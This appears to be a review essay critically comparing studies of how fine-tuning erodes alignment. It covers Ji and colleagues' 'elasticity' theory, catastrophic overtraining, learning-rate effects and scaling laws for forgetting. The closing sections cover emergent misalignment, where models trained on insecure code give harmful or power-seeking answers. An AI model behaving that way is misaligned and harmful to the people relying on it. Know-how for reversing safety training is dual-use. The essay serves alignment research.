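Suppose the data consist of a huge pretraining set, a small alignment set and an even smaller set from later fine-tuning. The compressor has only one set of probabilities, which is an average over the three datasets weighted by their size. The pretraining set dominates this average, so the compressor fits it closely and the alignment set only loosely. Ji and colleagues then calculate how quickly the compression of the two older datasets changes as the newest one grows:

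change for alignment data ≈ constant × (pretraining size / alignment size) × change for pretraining data

If a model is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and aligned on 1 billion, the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger. Ignoring the constant factor, a little new training would then disturb the aligned behaviour 10,000 times as much as the pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches less.

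The theorem needs several assumptions:

- All text consists of two symbols, and a model captures its statistics only to a limited depth, which increases with model size.
- The three datasets are statistically independent.
- The probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, with the same parameters for all three.
- The newest dataset is much smaller than the alignment set, which is much smaller than the pretraining set.

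Ji and colleagues regard the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem may be that their compressor handles all three datasets at once. Real models are trained on them in order, and later fine-tuning usually includes no pretraining text. The assumption that the datasets are independent is also doubtful, since data chosen to reverse alignment are closely related to the alignment data.

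The published proof also leaves the direction of the effect unclear. Ji and colleagues define the normalised compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so a rising rate should mean better compression, yet they interpret the rise as damage. The theorem covers dataset size but not the number of parameters, so the claim that elasticity increases with parameter count rests on experiments.

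### Whether alignment springs back

In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether moving a model back towards its starting point is easier than moving it forward. They fine-tuned three Llama models of 7B to 13B parameters and saved a snapshot of each after every third of the data. They then trained later snapshots on answers from earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on answers from later ones. Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons.

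The results are impressively consistent, but some of the differences are tiny. The losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721 in one comparison, and 0.2268 and 0.3229 in the most lopsided one. The two losses are also measured on different texts, and an earlier snapshot's answers may simply be easier to predict.

The second experiment is closer to what a developer would worry about. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or answering safely, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started with better scores than those trained on fewer, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour.

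The better-aligned models could have fallen faster because they started with higher scores. Suppose that 100 opposing examples close half of the gap between a model's score and a floor of 20. A model at 90 loses 35 points, and a model at 60 loses 20. But higher starting scores don't explain why the better-aligned models ended up below the others, which is the stronger evidence for elasticity.

To test the effect of size, the team repeated the second experiment with Qwen models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. Using DPO for the reversal gave the same trend on film reviews, as did training on negative reviews before positive ones.

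The swapped experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that larger models may just learn faster from whichever examples come last, as the scaling laws for fine-tuning would predict, without any special tendency to revert towards pretraining. Three sizes from one family are also weak evidence for a trend. A 72B model showed elasticity too, but Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to test quantitatively whether elasticity grows with parameter count.

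The study also varied the amount of pretraining, using snapshots of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Snapshots with more pretraining lost the desired behaviour faster at first, and earlier snapshots, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, showed the same pattern. This matches the theorem, in which a larger pretraining set makes alignment relatively weaker. But longer pretraining can also make a model more fragile in general, which may explain the same result.

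### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

More pretraining usually lowers the loss after fine-tuning, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where it made the fine-tuned model worse in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned six snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at points between 40 billion and 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, later snapshots were always better.

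When both were fine-tuned on 180,000 assistant answers, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than its earlier snapshot at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a test of school science. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on half as many tokens. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". They chose the learning rate separately for each snapshot, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the drop.

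OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such drop up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the 1B model started to get worse at around 2,500. If the drop depends on this ratio, a 7B model would start to get worse at about 17 trillion tokens. The 7B K2-Horizon model was trained on 22 trillion, so the drop could already affect models of that size.

Springer and colleagues think this happens because longer training makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed strength to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. At first, the benefit of extra training outweighed the extra damage, but eventually the damage grew faster than the benefit. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate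 produced the same pattern.

A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose a two-layer linear network learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the pretraining loss by σ². It also gives the noise another direction in which to do harm, which adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss, where d is the number of dimensions and γ² is the variance of the noise. Learning the feature is therefore worthwhile only if

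σ > 2dγ²

Each new feature is weaker than the one before, so with enough noise the network eventually reaches features that do more harm than good. It reaches them sooner when the noise is stronger.

Most of these measurements concern general ability, and all the models started as base models, so the study doesn't show that refusals wear off faster after long pretraining. It does suggest another explanation for the TinyLlama result. If every change to the weights does more damage in a heavily pretrained model, alignment will disappear faster whether or not the model is returning to its pretraining behaviour. Measuring general ability during the reversal could help distinguish the two explanations, since it should barely change under elasticity but fall along with alignment under general fragility.

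### Too many tokens or too low a learning rate

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the OLMo snapshots don't isolate the effect of token count. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so later snapshots also differ from earlier ones in learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling learning rate drives the overtraining problem.

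Their explanation depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights shift slightly. Large training steps overshoot in very sharp regions, so in standard theory a learning rate η keeps sharpness below about 2/η. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit. Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, so the model can settle in a sharp region where later fine-tuning easily does damage.

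Two of the models in the study, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat during this period and rose quickly once the learning rate began to fall. When the researchers fine-tuned snapshots of SmolLM3, forgetting jumped at the same point. The number of training tokens had been growing all along, so it cannot explain the sudden change by itself.

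Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained 1B and 8B models with different learning-rate schedules, then fine-tuned all of them on Tülu 3 data. Before fine-tuning, models with a constant learning rate scored lower than the best alternative, by 1.7 points at 1B and 0.8 at 8B. After fine-tuning, they scored higher by 0.3 and 1.1 points. The advantage also held when pretraining continued to 2 trillion tokens. The differences are small, but they come from changing the schedule itself. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also reports less forgetting when pretraining controls sharpness.

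The learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, every model's learning rate fell to zero, yet models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, which might account for some of the added sensitivity. But large changes to the weights did more damage than sharpness alone would predict. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining of OLMo can make the outcome of fine-tuning less stable, which is compatible with either cause.

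The learning rate during fine-tuning also affects how much general ability a model keeps. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Lower rates preserved more general ability. Doubling the step size roughly doubles how far the model's representations move, but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Reaching the same loss in larger steps therefore disturbs more of what the model had already learned.

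### Whether larger models forget less

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) tried to predict forgetting with a formula. The study fine-tuned one model, the 7B chat version of Llama 2, using LoRA on instruction data or recent news articles. Forgetting increased as a power of the number of weights trained and of the number of training steps, plus a constant. The study varied the number of weights trained but not the size of the model, so the formula can't show whether larger models forget less.

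Kalajdzievski measured forgetting on encyclopedia text by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the tokens the original model would have chosen. This measure can detect changes that don't show up in accuracy. In one test, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model changed its answer to almost a third of the questions.

On this measure, forgetting rose almost in a straight line as the fine-tuning loss fell (R² of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two datasets). Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights avoids forgetting, because both also limit what the model learns. Rofin and colleagues, however, found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting at the same training loss. Sample outputs from Kalajdzievski's experiments also show the chat model losing some of its safe behaviour after training on news articles that had nothing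 to do with safety.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, did vary model size. The Apple researchers pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, which followed this law:

rise in loss = A × D^β / [(1 + B × p) × N]^α + E

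D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the fraction of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. Because N is in the denominator, larger models forget less.

For scientific papers, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. Doubling the model size reduces the first term by 40%, while using ten times as much fine-tuning data doubles it. After fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of papers, the first term calculated from the published constants is 0.62 nats for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest. Mixing in 1% pretraining text reduces the term by about 75%, as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

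Each model was trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also saw more pretraining data, which may account for some of the benefit of size. All of the models were much smaller than current assistants. Like Wei and colleagues, Bethune and colleagues attribute the smaller models' losses to limited capacity.

Bethune and colleagues measured how well pretraining survives, whereas Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost alignment faster. Both findings could be true of the same large model, which might keep its general knowledge and still lose its recent safety training quickly. This would fit the elasticity argument, under which pretrained behaviour should last.

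Results for larger models are also inconsistent. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more knowledge and reasoning. According to Kalajdzievski, one score in that study, on the social science part of the general knowledge test MMLU, fell from 36% to 26%. Guessing on this four-choice test gives 25%, so a small model's score can't fall much if it starts near that level. This could partly explain why larger models appeared to forget more.

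In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on newer models, which had already been through alignment training. They fine-tuned seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 4B to 80B parameters on legal or medical data, using the same settings for all. They measured changes in knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour and how reliably the models followed instructions. The pattern of losses differed between model families but did not depend consistently on size.

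Some of the losses did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. After legal training, an 80B Qwen model scored slightly higher on knowledge and instruction following, but its performance across languages dropped by 16.4%. SFT caused the largest losses in the study. DPO caused smaller ones, and using it after SFT reversed some of the losses from SFT. A developer who wants alignment to last may therefore gain more from choosing the later training method carefully than from choosing a larger model.

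### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's behaviour on topics the new data don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave harmful or power-seeking answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Their best-known figure, a misalignment rate of 20%, came from eight questions selected for interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

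In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether the effect depends on model size. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, ranging from 4B to 671B parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings on subjects such as deception and power, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The difference between the two copies' scores separates the effect of the insecure code from the general effect of fine-tuning.

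GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67. It rose to 0.90 when the models were trained on reckless medical advice instead of code.

The code result depends heavily on the few largest models. Among the nine models with up to 120 billion parameters, the published differences have a correlation with model size of only about 0.3, which could easily be chance in such a small group. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest there may be a threshold around 200 billion parameters, although their figure for GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. The models also differ in ways other than size. The base and post-trained versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 are the same size, but the post-trained version's score dropped by 3.7 points and the base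 version's by 1.8.

Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared 12 models from 270 million to 235 billion parameters and found roughly the same rate of misalignment in all the models above 1 billion. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on four datasets with four optimisers, the algorithms that turn training errors into changes to the weights. Misalignment varied sevenfold across the optimisers, with Muon preserving alignment best and Lion worst.

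| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Jason and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | 4B to 671B | 270M to 235B |
| Families | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS | Gemma, Llama, Qwen |
| Main comparison | Insecure code against secure code | Optimisers, datasets, sizes and batch sizes |
| Effect of size | Correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice | No systematic effect above 1B |

The disagreement may come partly from the range of model sizes tested. The second study includes no model as large as DeepSeek-V3.1, so its results don't rule out an effect that appears only in the very largest models. However, it does include a 235B model, which is above the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein propose.

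How thoroughly each model learned the task could explain more of the difference in misalignment between models. Jason and colleagues found that models with a lower training loss tended to be more misaligned, and that learning rate and batch size affected misalignment only by changing this loss. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for about 40 steps, with a separate learning rate for each. A larger model may have learned the task sooner and spent more of those steps training after that.

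Schreiber and Goldstein's snapshots support this explanation. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8, before any measurable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of task performance. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept almost all task performance. A fairer comparison of model sizes would stop each model at the same task performance, and neither study seems to have done this across its full range of sizes.

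Stopping training early worked less well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared much sooner, and no model could keep 90% of its task performance without becoming misaligned. The training examples were harmful advice, so the behaviour the models learned overlapped with what the test measured. The high correlation with model size in this experiment may therefore partly reflect how well larger models learned to give bad advice.

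The optimisers produced different amounts of misalignment even at the same training loss, so their effect did not come only from how well the models learned. Adam, a widely used optimiser, and Lion concentrated the LoRA update in a few directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly. Adding a penalty that encouraged an even spread substantially improved alignment for Adam and Lion, with almost no increase in training loss. With Adam, the penalty eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

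This explanation is incomplete, because Lion still performed much worse than Muon even with the penalty. SGD, a simpler optimiser, had the most concentrated updates, yet the penalty made its results worse. Jason and colleagues also caution that the standard test for emergent misalignment has known flaws, which might hide an effect of size. They add that some related kinds of unexpected generalisation seem to depend on size.
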